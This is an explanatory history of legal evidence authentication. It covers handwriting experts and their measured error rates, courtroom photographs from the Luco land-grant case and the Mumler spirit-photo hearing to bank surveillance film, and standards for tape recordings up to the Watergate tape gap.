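Osborn also wanted experts to give reasons. He showed juries enlarged photographs of the writings side by side and pointed out each feature, so that the opposing party could dispute it. This was an improvement on a witness who simply swore to knowing the handwriting. However, he had no figures for how common each feature was and no rule for how many differences were enough to indicate a different writer, so two examiners could agree about every feature and still disagree about who wrote the document.

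Osborn's reputation grew anyway. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on the law of evidence, wrote an admiring introduction to his book. In 1935 Osborn and seven other examiners testified that Bruno Hauptmann had written the ransom notes in the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son. The conviction made handwriting analysis famous, and judges became much less sceptical of it. In 1942 Osborn became the first president of the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners. Nobody had yet tested his method on a large scale, and even examiners he had trained could make serious mistakes with it. In the early 1970s his family's firm authenticated letters that the novelist Clifford Irving had forged in the name of the billionaire Howard Hughes.

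### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid more than 9 million marks for about 60 volumes. Its reporter Gerd Heidemann had obtained them from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had forged them.

*Stern* had asked handwriting examiners to check a few pages first. They included Max Frei-Sulzer, a Swiss former police scientist, and Ordway Hilton, an American who had written one of the profession's standard textbooks. Both concluded that the writing was Hitler's. But some of the reference samples came from Heidemann's collection of Hitler papers, and Kujau had forged those as well, so the examiners were partly comparing his forgeries with each other.

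Comparing handwriting can show that the same person wrote two documents, but it cannot identify that person unless someone has established where the samples came from. Barthélemy Germon had raised much the same objection to Mabillon's model charters in 1703, and English judges had worried about the problem before 1854. A list of who had supplied each sample would have protected *Stern* better than another handwriting expert.

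Within two weeks of the announcement, tests of the materials proved that the diaries were forged. Scientists working with the West German Federal Archives found a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers began using only after the war, and the bindings contained modern synthetic fibres. This evidence did not depend on judging the shapes of letters or on samples that Kujau could have supplied. Such tests would have been much less useful against a forger who had found blank notebooks from the 1930s. A court sent Kujau and Heidemann to prison in 1985.

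### The challenge in *Starzecpyzel*

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check scientific testimony before a jury hears it. A judge should ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it. Handwriting examiners could not answer any of these questions well.

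In *United States v. Starzecpyzel*, a federal judge in New York, McKenna (1995), held a three-day hearing on handwriting experts. Prosecutors alleged that Roberta and Eileen Starzecpyzel had taken more than 100 works of art from Roberta's aunt, Ethel Brownstone, and sold them through auction houses. The examiner Gus Lesnevich had compared two disputed Brownstone signatures with 224 genuine ones and concluded that the two were not genuine. For instance, the capital E leaned to the right in 219 of the genuine signatures, and only five had a slant like the one in the disputed signatures. Because Brownstone had sometimes written her E that way, this feature could not prove much alone. Lesnevich listed eight such differences and combined them by judgement, whereas Peirce had multiplied probabilities.

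Mary Kelly, a senior figure in the body that certifies examiners, defended the field at the hearing. McKenna asked her about a hypothetical writer whose lowercase L always slants between 8 and 12 degrees to the right. Would a slant of 14 degrees point to somebody else, or would it take 17, or 19? She replied that examiners had no such numerical standard, and she could not name a study showing that they had enough statistical data to identify writers.

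McKenna ruled that he would have to exclude the testimony if he judged it as science. He admitted it instead as testimony based on practical skill, comparing examiners to harbour pilots, who learn to steer through a particular channel by doing it for years. He planned to tell the jury that examiners were more like skilled craftsmen than scientists. He also considered barring examiners from using their nine-level scale of certainty, because nobody had shown that they could make such fine distinctions.

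One weakness in the comparison with pilots is that a pilot who makes a serious mistake runs aground, while an examiner may never find out that an opinion was wrong. Years of practice may therefore make examiners more confident without making them more accurate. McKenna also held it against the defendants that they had not shown the method to be faulty, although examiners were in a much better position to test it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled out his solution by requiring judges to check the reliability of all expert testimony, whether or not it is scientific. Some state courts still saw little need to check handwriting testimony. Massachusetts courts considered it too firmly established to need any preliminary screening, according to the state Superior Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Glyman* (2003).

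The few tests that existed gave mixed results. In 1984 a testing programme sent crime laboratories three threatening letters and handwriting samples from six suspects. One suspect had written the third letter while imitating the handwriting in the first two letters. Of the 23 laboratories that returned results, 17 noticed that the third letter had a different author, but none identified the suspect who wrote it.

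Examiners did better at the narrower task of telling real signatures from forged ones. In a 2001 experiment by the engineer Moshe Kam and colleagues, professionals accepted forged signatures as genuine about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6.5 per cent for laypeople. The professionals wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of genuine signatures, compared with 26 per cent for laypeople. *United States v. Hidalgo*, a 2002 decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, cites an unpublished Australian test in which examiners were right 91.5 per cent of the time when they called a signature a forgery and 98.2 per cent when they called one genuine. These are the most relevant figures for a disputed will or cheque, but they come from small tests whose forgeries may have been easier or harder to spot than those in real cases.

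### What the largest study found

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues report the largest test so far. They recruited 86 practising examiners and assigned each 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison paired one questioned sample, usually half a page long, with up to five samples from a known writer. The known writer had written the questioned sample in 44 of the comparisons and someone else had in the other 56, but the examiners did not know these numbers. They could answer that the known writer had written the questioned sample, probably had, probably had not, or had not, or that they could reach no conclusion.

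| Examiners' answer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The main error rates are 3.1 per cent for false positives, where examiners firmly linked a document to the wrong person, and 1.1 per cent for false negatives, where they firmly ruled out the real writer.

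To make the test hard, the team used software and human reviewers to find different people with similar handwriting, and left out the pairs that their own examiners thought were easy. The false positive rate was 8.7 per cent for the ten pairs that came from twins and 2.5 per cent for the others. One pair of twins produced 23 false identifications, counting repeat attempts, and the examiners rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide in such a case.

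Nearly half of the examiners made at least one false positive, but eight people made more than half of all the false positives. Examiners who had less than two years of formal training, or who had not met other professional training guidelines, gave firm answers more often and got more of them wrong. Years of experience had no detectable effect. When examiners unknowingly saw the same comparison twice, they gave exactly the same answer 68 per cent of the time, though they hardly ever switched from one firm conclusion to the opposite one.

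The test was harder than ordinary casework in some ways, since the examiners saw only digital images, could not ask for more samples and had no colleague to check their conclusions. When one examiner made a false identification, another examiner given the same pair made the same firm mistake only 7.9 per cent of the time, so an independent second opinion should catch most of these errors. But the test was also easier in that it included no signatures and no writers who were disguising their handwriting or imitating someone else's. It therefore provides little evidence about the forgeries in the Howland and *Starzecpyzel* cases.

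In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, the psychologist Kukucka (2022) argued that the false positive rate of 3.1 per cent was too low. He left out comparisons on which examiners reached no conclusion, and counted wrong answers of "probably written" as errors, since jurors may treat them much like firm answers. This gave a rate of 8.2 per cent. He also reported a rate of 9.1 per cent for examiners who finished every comparison, and said that the others had declined some. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that examiners could not choose which comparisons to do, and that the studies he cited did not show that jurors treat the two kinds of answer alike. But they also corrected his 8.2 per cent to 9.3 per cent.

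Both ways of counting are legitimate. The 3.1 per cent is the relevant figure for a lawyer facing an expert who says "he wrote it", and the 9.3 per cent is for someone who wants to know how often examiners point towards the wrong person when they give any opinion at all. The FBI funded the study, as Scientific American reported, and several of the researchers work there, but they published the examiners' responses so that critics could do their own calculations.

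As with screening videos for fakes, the share of wrong identifications also depends on how often the suspect is the real writer. If the suspect wrote 900 of 1,000 documents, examiners with the study's error rates will make about 486 correct firm identifications and 3 false ones. If the suspect wrote only 100, they will make about 54 correct firm identifications and 28 false ones, so roughly a third will be wrong.

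One way to keep these questions apart is to report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the suspect wrote the document with how probable it would be if somebody else did. Peirce had tried to calculate only one of these probabilities, the chance that two genuine signatures would match so closely. CSAFE (2025), an American centre for forensic statistics, describes research that computes such ratios from scores for how similar two documents are. If pairs by the same writer reach a given score 100 times as often as pairs by different writers, for example, the ratio is 100. Unlike the centre's earlier method, this one does not assume that the real writer is on a fixed list of suspects, but it does require a good choice of different-writer pairs, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing them. Examiners have been slow to adopt such measures. In the study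 by Hicklin and colleagues, 76 of the 86 examiners did not use likelihood ratios or any other measure of probability in their reports.

Courts were partly right to trust handwriting experts, but they had no good evidence for doing so when they began. In tests, trained examiners can tell writers apart far better than chance, even when the handwriting is similar, and they seem to be better than laypeople at spotting forged signatures. The tests do not support the near-certainty that Osborn and his colleagues conveyed to juries in the 1930s, least of all when a skilled writer is trying to deceive. Nobody measured whether the experts' testimony helped juries reach correct verdicts more often, or whether it made people more willing to rely on signed documents.

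## Photographs in the courtroom, from 1859 to the surveillance camera

Both sides in the Howland case called photographers, who put many pictures into evidence. According to Carter, Hetty Robinson's lawyer objected that nobody could establish the conditions in which the photographers had worked, and called the pictures "hearsay of the sun". The complaint was reasonable, because a lawyer can ask a witness where she was standing and how good her eyesight is, but can't question a photograph. A photographer could also retouch a negative or combine two of them, and the print might look no different from an unaltered one.

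### A forged land grant in California

The U.S. Supreme Court had already relied on photographs a few years earlier, in a land dispute. After the United States took California from Mexico, holders of land grants from Mexican governors had to prove them to American officials. In *Luco et al. v. United States* (1859), Juan and José Luco claimed about 270,000 acres. They had bought the land from José de la Rosa, who supposedly received it in December 1845 from Pío Pico, the last Mexican governor. De la Rosa mended clothes, taught music and looked after a billiard table for a local general. He had been poor for years, and his neighbours had never heard of the grant.

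The government's lawyers said that Pico's signature and the official seal were forged. A photographer named Vance photographed the evidence and swore to the copies in a deposition. One sheet showed the disputed signature alongside all of Pico's signatures from that month's land files, in date order, with the archive number of each file. Another showed the disputed seal surrounded by genuine impressions. The justices in Washington could then compare the signatures and seals without the originals.

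The first sheet also dealt with an old objection to comparing handwriting, that each side would pick the samples that suited it. The government had included every signature from the month, all from official files that neither side had written for the lawsuit. The unbroken run of numbers showed that no file was missing.

The Lucos' lawyers answered that the seal was a crude stamp. Clerks blackened it with grease and candle soot and pressed it on by hand, so no two impressions would match exactly. This was a fair point, but the second sheet showed the justices how much genuine impressions varied. The government's lawyer pointed out more than 20 differences between those impressions and the disputed one, and Pico's former secretary, José Covarrubias, had testified that the office had only one stamp.

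Pico had seen only a traced copy of the grant when he gave his later testimony. He said the signature appeared to be his, but he could not remember the document. In the lower court's decision, *Luco et al. v. United States* (1858), Hoffman called this testimony "singularly guarded".

Justice Grier wrote for the Supreme Court that the justices had compared the signatures "by means of photographic copies" and agreed that the signatures and the seal were forged. The court could have reached the same conclusion without the photographs. The grant did not appear in the archives, although officials had carefully registered the other grants from that month. According to a certificate, the regional assembly had approved the grant on 11 December 1845, but the assembly's journal showed that it had not met from October until March. A lawyer whom the Lucos had first consulted had seen an earlier version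 with the secretary's name misspelt in two different ways.

Covarrubias had written the later version himself, so comparing his handwriting would have made the grant look genuine. The court concluded that he had written it years later and backdated it. It then set a general rule that American courts should not accept a Mexican grant in California unless the archives contained some trace of it, and that former officials' memories could not substitute for that record. In *Palmer v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court soon applied the rule to another grant bearing Pico's name. *Luco* therefore did more to support official custody, the principle that Jenkinson later defended, than to support the use of photography.

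Nobody challenged the use of the photographs, and there was little reason to. They were copies of papers already in evidence, so anyone who suspected Vance of altering a signature could have checked the original. A photograph of a street accident is much harder to check, because nobody can go back and compare it with the accident.

### Faith in the camera

Many educated people thought such checks unnecessary. Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr., who later examined the Howland signature under a microscope, wrote in 1861 that nobody could tamper with a stereograph, a pair of photographs that looks three-dimensional through a viewer, without leaving obvious marks. A year earlier, a writer in *The Art-Journal* had written that a photograph "cannot deceive". In January 1869 the *American Law Register* published *The Legal Relations of Photographs*, an article on possible legal uses of photography. According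 to Carter, its author, known only as J.A.J., wanted courts to photograph witnesses as they testified, to preserve the signs of guilt or innocence in their faces. An English law journal reprinted part of the article and assured its readers that the suggestion was serious.

The best-known statement of this faith comes from a Georgia murder case, *Franklin v. State* (1882). The victim's throat had been cut, and the nature of the wound mattered, but the body had been buried. *The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) describes how Chief Justice James Jackson approved the use of a photograph. Jackson wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun." He thought the picture would be more accurate than anyone's memory, and asked why "this dumb witness" should not show the jury the truth.

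Lawyers quoted the passage for decades, not always accurately. In the original, the sun stamped the likeness of the "wound" on the photograph. *Photographs as Evidence*, by the Indiana lawyer Kenner (1905), replaced "wound" with "object". This misquotation turned a remark about one man's injury into a claim about photographs in general.

People knew that photographers could fake pictures. Staged and combined photographs had circulated since the earliest years of the medium, and Carter finds that viewers understood how photographers made them. In a double exposure, for example, a photographer exposes the same plate twice, so that a figure from the first picture appears faintly in the second. Legal writers of the time mostly didn't discuss what such fakery meant for evidence, but a few months after J.A.J.'s article appeared, a New York court spent a week on that question.

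### The hearing of William Mumler

William Mumler, a former jewellery engraver from Boston, sold portraits in which a faint second figure hovered near the sitter. He said the figures were spirits of the dead, and many of his customers were grieving, according to Connecticut College. By 1869 he was working from a gallery on Broadway in New York. P. V. Hickey, the science reporter of the *New York World*, had Mumler make a set of pictures for him and decided they were produced by ordinary photographic methods, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Shades Of The Departed (2008), a blog about old photographs. Hickey complained to the authorities, who charged Mumler with fraud.

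The hearing lasted seven days, and the police justice, Dowling, only had to decide whether to send the case to a grand jury. Dowling had refused to let anyone seize Mumler's equipment when Hickey complained, so the prosecution could not show how Mumler had made the pictures. Instead, it set out to prove that an ordinary photographer could make identical ones without the sitter noticing.

Hull, in *Mumler and Henry Newton's Photographic Association* (1869), gives a photographer's account of the evidence. Oscar Mason copied a figure onto a small piece of mica, a transparent mineral, and fixed it to a stick with a pin in the end. A photographer could slip the mica into the camera while focusing, so that the figure appeared on the plate along with the sitter, and then take it out again. Mason tried his tricks on about half a dozen people, one of whom understood photography well, and another photographer,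 Abraham Bogardus, did the same to the showman P. T. Barnum. None of them spotted the trick, although they all knew the spirit picture would be fake and watched the whole process, from the cleaning of the glass to the development of the negative.

The experiment was small and informal, and the people who ran it wanted Mumler convicted. Still, if suspicious observers could not catch a photographer faking a picture, a widow hoping to see her husband was very unlikely to. She could honestly swear that she had watched everything and seen nothing wrong, but her testimony would be almost no evidence that the photograph was genuine.

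The pictures also contained evidence of fakery. In one, Hull noticed that the light fell on the opposite side of the ghost's face from the sitter's. The ghost was supposedly reaching around the man from behind to hold a bouquet in front of him, which was impossible because her upper arm hung straight down. The sitter had not recognised her as his wife until a believer told him that it looked like her. The prosecution also showed that the same "ghost" appeared in pictures from Boston and New York and was a person who was still alive, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*.

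Dowling dropped the charges anyway. He said he personally believed there had been trickery, but the prosecution had failed to prove its case. Hull was furious, and argued that sending Mumler to a grand jury required only probable cause, just as a murder case could go ahead before anyone knew whether the killer had fired from behind a fence or a tree. Hull was not neutral, since he and Hickey belonged to the same photographic society, which passed a resolution condemning the decision. But his argument is strong. Proof that photographers can fake a picture does not show that a particular picture is fake, but finding that the supposed spirit in it is a living person comes close.

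Mumler went back to taking spirit photographs. The American Museum of Photography says he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence, and that he destroyed all his negatives shortly before he died in 1884.

The photographs were the subject of the alleged crime, so the prosecution had to prove that they were fake. A party that offers a photograph as evidence of something else has to show that the photograph is genuine. Judges still had to decide what evidence was enough to show this.

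### Why judges compared photographs to maps

In an English bigamy trial of 1864, *R. v. Tolson*, a photograph helped identify the accused's first husband. Justice Willes told the jury that the picture was only a visible form of the impression in the witnesses' minds, and was therefore much like their spoken description of the husband. Some American judges trusted photographs more. In 1874 Pennsylvania's chief justice took judicial notice of photography, accepting without proof that it was a reliable way of making likenesses. But in 1877 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that photographs of documents depended too much on materials and conditions to replace the originals.

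In *Cowley v. People* (1881), New York's highest court treated a photograph much like a painted portrait. Jurors could see the photograph if a witness swore that it was a good likeness, and the other side could dispute it. American courts had generally adopted this approach by the end of the 1880s, according to Carter, and English courts followed by the mid-1890s. Lawyers now call this approach pictorial testimony.

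The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin reconstructs the reasoning behind the rule in her 1998 article *The Image of Truth*, which Carter summarises. Judges already treated maps and diagrams as illustrations of a witness's testimony, not as evidence in themselves. By putting photographs in the same category, they could admit a new technology without writing new rules for it. They also kept spoken testimony at the centre of the trial, where the other side could cross-examine the person who vouched for the picture. As people became more aware of retouching in the 1880s, judges had another reason to insist on a witness.

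John Henry Wigmore stated the rule in his 1904 treatise on evidence, writing that a picture without a person to vouch for it was "mere waste paper". The witness did not have to be the photographer. Under the modern American rules, according to Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence*, the witness "can be anyone at all" who knows what the picture depicts.

This made the rule easy to apply. A neighbour could vouch for a photograph of a road without knowing anything about lenses. The rule even worked for a staged picture. In *City of Huntington v. Lusch*, one of the cases Kenner collected, a man sued an Indiana city because a tree stump in the street had frightened his horse, which ran over an unprotected drop and died. Before anyone photographed the stump, somebody had rolled it into a vacant lot and somebody else had put it back. The plaintiff swore that it was where it had been on the day of the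 accident, and the appeal court approved the picture. Since everyone knew the stump had been moved, the city could challenge his memory of its original position.

The rule was much weaker when nobody knew that a photograph had been altered. Suppose a witness to a collision at night remembers the road, the two wagons and the bridge, but not whether the second wagon had a lamp. A retoucher paints one in. The witness looks at the picture, recognises everything else and sincerely swears that it is accurate. She may even start to remember the lamp. Cross-examination will not help much, because she isn't lying. A witness who is willing to lie can vouch for a complete fabrication, and the rule does not require anyone to examine the negative.

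Siegel writes that in practice photographs often worked as independent proof, even though legal doctrine treated them as illustrations of a witness's testimony, and that lawyers, juries and many judges understood this. A jury looking at a picture of a slashed throat, for example, probably did not think of it as part of the doctor's testimony.

### Pictures of things nobody saw

Courts admitted X-rays, discovered in 1895, even though they did not fit the rule, because nobody could look inside a patient and swear that the picture matched. In an Illinois case that Kenner describes, a passenger said a collision between two electric cars had displaced his heart. The operator who made the X-ray testified that he did such work regularly and that the picture was accurate. The railway company's expert later called the picture nearly useless, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that this did not justify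 excluding it. In effect, the judges were relying on the operator's skill and equipment, though lawyers went on describing X-rays as illustrations.

The California case *People v. Doggett* (1948) raised the same problem with an ordinary camera. Police searched the flat where a married couple lived and ran a photography business, and found a picture of the couple engaged in a sexual act that was then a crime. Only the defendants could have sworn to the picture's accuracy, and they did not testify at trial about whether it was genuine.

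*People v. Doggett* (Barnard, 1948) describes how the prosecution authenticated the photograph. The landlord identified the couple and the rooms. An officer photographed the flat, and the furniture and the pictures on the walls matched those in the original photograph. Police had found developing equipment in the kitchen. A photographic expert testified that the picture was a straightforward print, not a composite, and that details in it showed that one of the couple had operated the camera. The appeal court held that this evidence was at least as reliable as the memory of a witness who might have an interest in the case. It did not ask how often the expert was wrong, though nobody had offered any reason to doubt him. The court overturned the couple's conviction on a second charge because other photographs, though equally genuine, did not clearly show the offence.

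California's Supreme Court stated the new theory openly in *People v. Bowley* (1963). A woman named Joan testified that she and Walter Bowley had been filmed taking part in an illegal sexual act, and the prosecution showed the film. California did not allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone. Under Wigmore's theory, the film only illustrated Joan's testimony and could not corroborate it, so it had to count as separate evidence to support a conviction.

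Peters (1963), in *People v. Bowley*, rejected Wigmore's theory as a complete account of photographs. The theory would exclude a picture from a camera triggered when someone opens a door at night, or a photograph of a crowd that turns out to show a crime the photographer never noticed. Peters concluded that a photograph could itself be evidence of what it showed, which is known as the silent witness theory.

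Bowley still won his appeal. The film could be evidence in itself only if it was authentic, and the prosecution had only Joan to say that it was. Peters wrote that accepting the film as corroboration would let the prosecution "pull itself up by its own bootstraps". Under the theory, someone still had to vouch for a picture, but that person could vouch for how it came to exist without having seen the events in it. According to Draper in *People v. Bowley*, a judge sitting without a jury convicted Bowley at a second trial, and he appealed again.

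The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, allowed both theories. A party can authenticate a photograph through a witness who knows the scene, under Rule 901(b)(1), or by showing that the process or system that made it produces an accurate result, under Rule 901(b)(9). The drafters' note on the second provision, reproduced in *Rule 902*, gives X-rays as the familiar example and computers as a newer one. Courts have since applied that provision to surveillance photographs.

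The lawyer's choice of theory also affects whether the court requires an original. The committee note to the U.S. Code's *Rule 1002* (2015) explains that the requirement applies when a picture is independent proof, such as an automatic photograph of a bank robber, but not when a witness merely uses a picture to illustrate testimony.

### How a lawyer gets surveillance film admitted

Suppose a robber orders everyone in a bank to lie face down, and a film camera above the door photographs him. If a teller had watched the robbery, she could vouch for the pictures in the old way. Peck describes a 1968 federal bank robbery case in which a teller's testimony got about 60 photographs admitted. But in our example nobody saw enough to vouch for the pictures, so the prosecutor has to prove that the camera system was reliable.

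The prosecutor first calls the bank's security manager, who was out of the building at the time. She explains where the camera is fixed, which part of the room it covers, and whether it runs all day or starts when someone presses an alarm. She probably does not have to explain how film records light, because courts accept that without proof. *Process or System* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018) notes that the prosecutor may need an expert to show that a less familiar system is accurate.

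She then gives evidence that the camera was working that day. A maintenance log helps, as do the frames from before and after the robbery if they show an ordinary morning at the bank. She also identifies the counter and the doors in the pictures.

The time of the robbery needs its own evidence. In *State v. Pulphus*, a Rhode Island case, a witness described a permanently installed camera that pointed at a clock and a calendar as well as at the customers, so each photograph showed the date and time. Somebody still has to confirm that the clock and calendar were correct.

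The prosecutor then establishes the chain of custody. The manager testifies about who took the film out of the camera, and a police officer about who received it, sealed it and delivered it to the laboratory. A technician explains how the laboratory developed the film and testifies that the prints came from that roll. Without this evidence, the prosecutor has not shown that the prints came from the bank's camera.

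Printing can introduce errors too. California courts presume that a printout matches the stored image, but *Photographs & recordings*, a guide to the state's evidence law, stresses that this presumption does not prove that the image fairly shows the scene.

Finally, the prosecutor has to connect the man in the pictures with the defendant. The jury can do some of this itself. In Bowley's first trial, the man in the film wore a turban and had dark grease on his face. After two hours of discussion, the jurors asked Bowley to stand in front of them without his glasses. They later watched part of the film again and convicted him eight minutes afterwards.

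A judge might not require every step, because the standard in Rule 901(a) is low. In *United States v. Rembert* (1988), robbers kidnapped a woman at a cash machine in Virginia and used her card to steal $150. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Reginald T. Rembert*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted photographs based on testimony about how they were made and on what they showed. The defence could still point out a missing signature or a faulty clock to the jury.

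The main drawback of this method is that it takes up the time of people who know about cameras and nothing about the crime. As Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains, Rule 902(13) now lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, provided that the other side gets notice. That saves the manager a day in court, but the opponent has to take the initiative to question her.

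According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, law professor Edward Imwinkelried argues that Rule 901(b)(9) does not belong among the authentication rules and that courts should instead judge AI-generated evidence by reliability standards. But when nobody saw a robbery, the camera's reliability is a large part of the evidence that the picture shows the robbery.

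### How often altered photographs reached court

Nobody seems to have counted how many altered photographs parties offered in court, or how many of them judges and juries caught. Carter's history gives no figure. American courts in the 1870s heard testimony that particular photographs had been tampered with or were misleading, but a few reported disputes are not enough to establish a rate. If nobody objected to a photograph at trial, as would happen with a successful forgery, the case usually left no record for later lawyers to find.

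Without a count of forgeries, the vouching rule's long survival is weak evidence that it worked. Courts kept the rule for digital photographs too, and in 2010 Carter knew of no significant case that had challenged their admissibility. The rule may have caught or deterred forgers, or there may have been few forgeries to catch. Convincing retouching took skill, and many of the photographs in Kenner's survey showed crossings, embankments and injured limbs that the other side could inspect.

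## Special tests for tape recordings and computer records

By the 1950s, anyone with a tape recorder, a razor blade and adhesive tape could cut the word "not" out of a recorded sentence and join the ends. The vouching rule for photographs gave little protection against this, because a witness can compare a picture of a road with the road but can rarely remember a conversation word for word. Some American judges therefore set a stricter test for tape recordings, and in 1984 the British Parliament set one for computer records. Both tests were later replaced by looser ones, and in England the change helped prosecutors convict innocent people.

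### Seven requirements for a tape

In 1958 two New York union officials, Thomas McKeever and Lawrence Morrison, stood trial for extorting $100 a week from a packing company. After the indictment, McKeever kept visiting the firm, and he or people working for him secretly recorded George and Jack Ball, brothers who helped run it and were prosecution witnesses. The defence wanted to play one of the tapes to show that George had changed his story.

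In *United States v. McKeever* (1958), George listened to the tape through earphones in court. He recognised McKeever's voice, and his brother's in the background, but not his own, and he couldn't say whether the tape contained the whole conversation. Judge Herlands of the federal district court refused to let the jury hear it until the defence had proved more. He drew a list of seven requirements for admitting recordings from earlier cases. His opinion doesn't explain each one, but the dangers they guard against are fairly clear.

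| What the proponent had to show | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| The device could record the conversation | The microphone was too weak or too far away to pick up the words |
| The operator was competent | Someone ran the tape at the wrong speed or recorded over part of it |
| The recording is authentic and correct | The tape contains a different conversation, or a staged one |
| Nobody has changed, added or deleted anything | Someone has spliced or erased the tape |
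| The court knows how the tape was kept | Someone swapped or edited it in storage |
| The speakers are identified | The jury attributes the words to the wrong person |
| The conversation was voluntary, in good faith and without inducement | Someone bribed or pressed the speaker into saying the words |

The list's requirement that a tape be "authentic and correct" nearly restates the question that the other items are supposed to answer. The requirement that the conversation be voluntary has nothing to do with whether the tape is genuine, since a genuine tape can record a confession that someone was paid to make.

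Herlands wrote that the defence did not need to give "a highly technical exposition" of the machine, and that courts should use the new technology. But he wanted to hear the evidence about the tape without the jury present, because a recording "cannot be cross-examined".

Meeting the requirements did not guarantee that a jury would hear the tape. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas McKeever and Lawrence Morrison* (1959) describes a recording McKeever made of Jack Ball with a small machine under his coat. At a hearing, McKeever and other witnesses convinced the judge that it was genuine, although only the last 16 of its 43 minutes were reasonably clear. The judge still kept it from the jury because it was full of McKeever's statements in his own favour, and he never testified before the jury, so nobody could question him there about them. His lawyer read out Jack Ball's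 words from a transcript instead. The appeal court approved of this, but ordered a new trial for other reasons.

### How the requirements became guidelines

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of midwestern states, adopted the whole list in *United States v. McMillan* (1974). The Fifth Circuit, in the South, was more selective. In *United States v. Biggins* (1977), it asked prosecutors to show that the operator was competent, the equipment recorded accurately, nobody had materially altered the recording, and the prosecution had identified the speakers correctly. The court put this burden on the government because prosecutors have the information about how a tape was made, while a defendant may hear it for the first time in court.

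The court then excused the prosecutors in the case from much of this burden. Ulysses Biggins had sold heroin to an undercover agent in a bugged flat. Nobody showed that the officer who made the recording had any training, and no witness swore that the tape was unaltered. An unknown person had also filtered noise from a copy. But the agent and an informant had both been in the room, and the tape matched their accounts. The court held that this was enough, and said that a judge's discretion should not give way to "formalistic adherence" to the court's own standard. According to a Justice Department brief, the court repeated the point in 1992.

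This works well if the two witnesses are honest and remember the conversation independently. But if the defence says they are lying, the prosecution uses their testimony to authenticate the tape and the tape to support their testimony. That comes close to the bootstrapping that California's Supreme Court had refused to accept in *Bowley*.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026) shows how far the same seven requirements have loosened. A jury found that Bailey Belt and his mother, Theodora, beat Elijah Morrison outside a house in South Dakota and ran him over with a car. A neighbour's security camera recorded the beating but not the car hitting him. The recording consisted of separate clips with gaps of up to 22 minutes, and a gap of almost five minutes began during the attack. The neighbour, Sybil Lone Eagle, died before the trial, and no witness could explain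 the gaps. The Belts argued that Morrison's sister had driven the car and that Lone Eagle, the sister's aunt, might have deleted the proof.

Two of the three judges upheld the convictions. They called the seven factors "merely helpful guidelines" and said the fire, the shouting, the dark car and the time stamps all matched other evidence. They also noted that some gaps fell in stretches where nothing was happening, which makes selective deletion less likely. Judge Kelly dissented. The FBI agent who downloaded the clips did not know the name of the phone app or the make of the camera, and nobody established whether the camera ran all the time or only when something moved.

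The majority had good reason to think that the footage was genuine. But agreement between the clips and the other evidence cannot show what happened in the gaps, which is what the defence was asking about. Kelly's objection is strong because the missing information would have been easy to obtain. The agent could have written down the camera's model on the day she collected the clips, and somebody who knew that model could have said whether it normally left gaps.

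Nobody seems to have counted how many genuine tapes the strict version of the test kept out, or how many edited ones reached juries after courts relaxed it.

### The gap in the Watergate tape

Most courts relied on the operator's word that nobody had altered a tape. The examination of a White House tape in 1973 and 1974 showed what scientists could learn from the tape itself.

The White House record *President Richard Nixon's Daily Diary* (1972) lists a meeting between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, on the morning of 20 June 1972. Three days earlier, police had caught burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. When prosecutors obtained the tape of the meeting, about 18½ minutes of it contained only a buzz. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have caused part of the gap when the telephone rang while she was transcribing the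 tape. She thought she had pressed the record button by mistake and kept her foot on the pedal that moved the tape, but she said the call lasted only about five minutes.

Chief Judge John Sirica appointed six experts in acoustics and recording whom both the prosecutors and the White House had accepted. Time's *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma* reported that they spent up to 300 working days on the tape, with Woods's recorder, a German Uher 5000, beside them. They listened to the recording, analysed its frequencies by computer, and brushed the tape with a fluid whose magnetic particles settled along the recorded signals and made them visible.

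The most useful marks came from the recorder's erase head, a small electromagnet that wipes the tape just before a second magnet records on it. When an operator switches off recording on a Uher 5000, the erase head leaves a pattern of four fine lines. Lifting a foot from the pedal stops the tape but does not leave this pattern. In the buzzing section, the experts found five sets of lines, each with a mark earlier on the tape where someone had started recording. They found four more starting marks without matching lines, probably because a later erasure had wiped out the lines. Someone had therefore worked the buttons by hand to record at least five separate segments, and perhaps nine.

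One accidental press could not have made five sets of marks, so Woods's mistake could not explain the whole gap. White House lawyers had also suggested that her lamp and typewriter caused the buzz. According to Time, the experts tested both and could not reproduce the sound. They did reproduce it with a faulty part in the recorder that let in hum from the power supply, but not after they replaced the part.

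In its report of 15 January 1974, filed with the White House diary, the panel concluded that the tape appeared to be an original and had no splices. Woods's recorder had "probably" produced the whole buzz, but another machine with the same fault might have made the same sound. The erased section had probably contained speech, since fragments of speech-like sound survived in three tiny spots that the erase head had missed. The experts could not recover any words.

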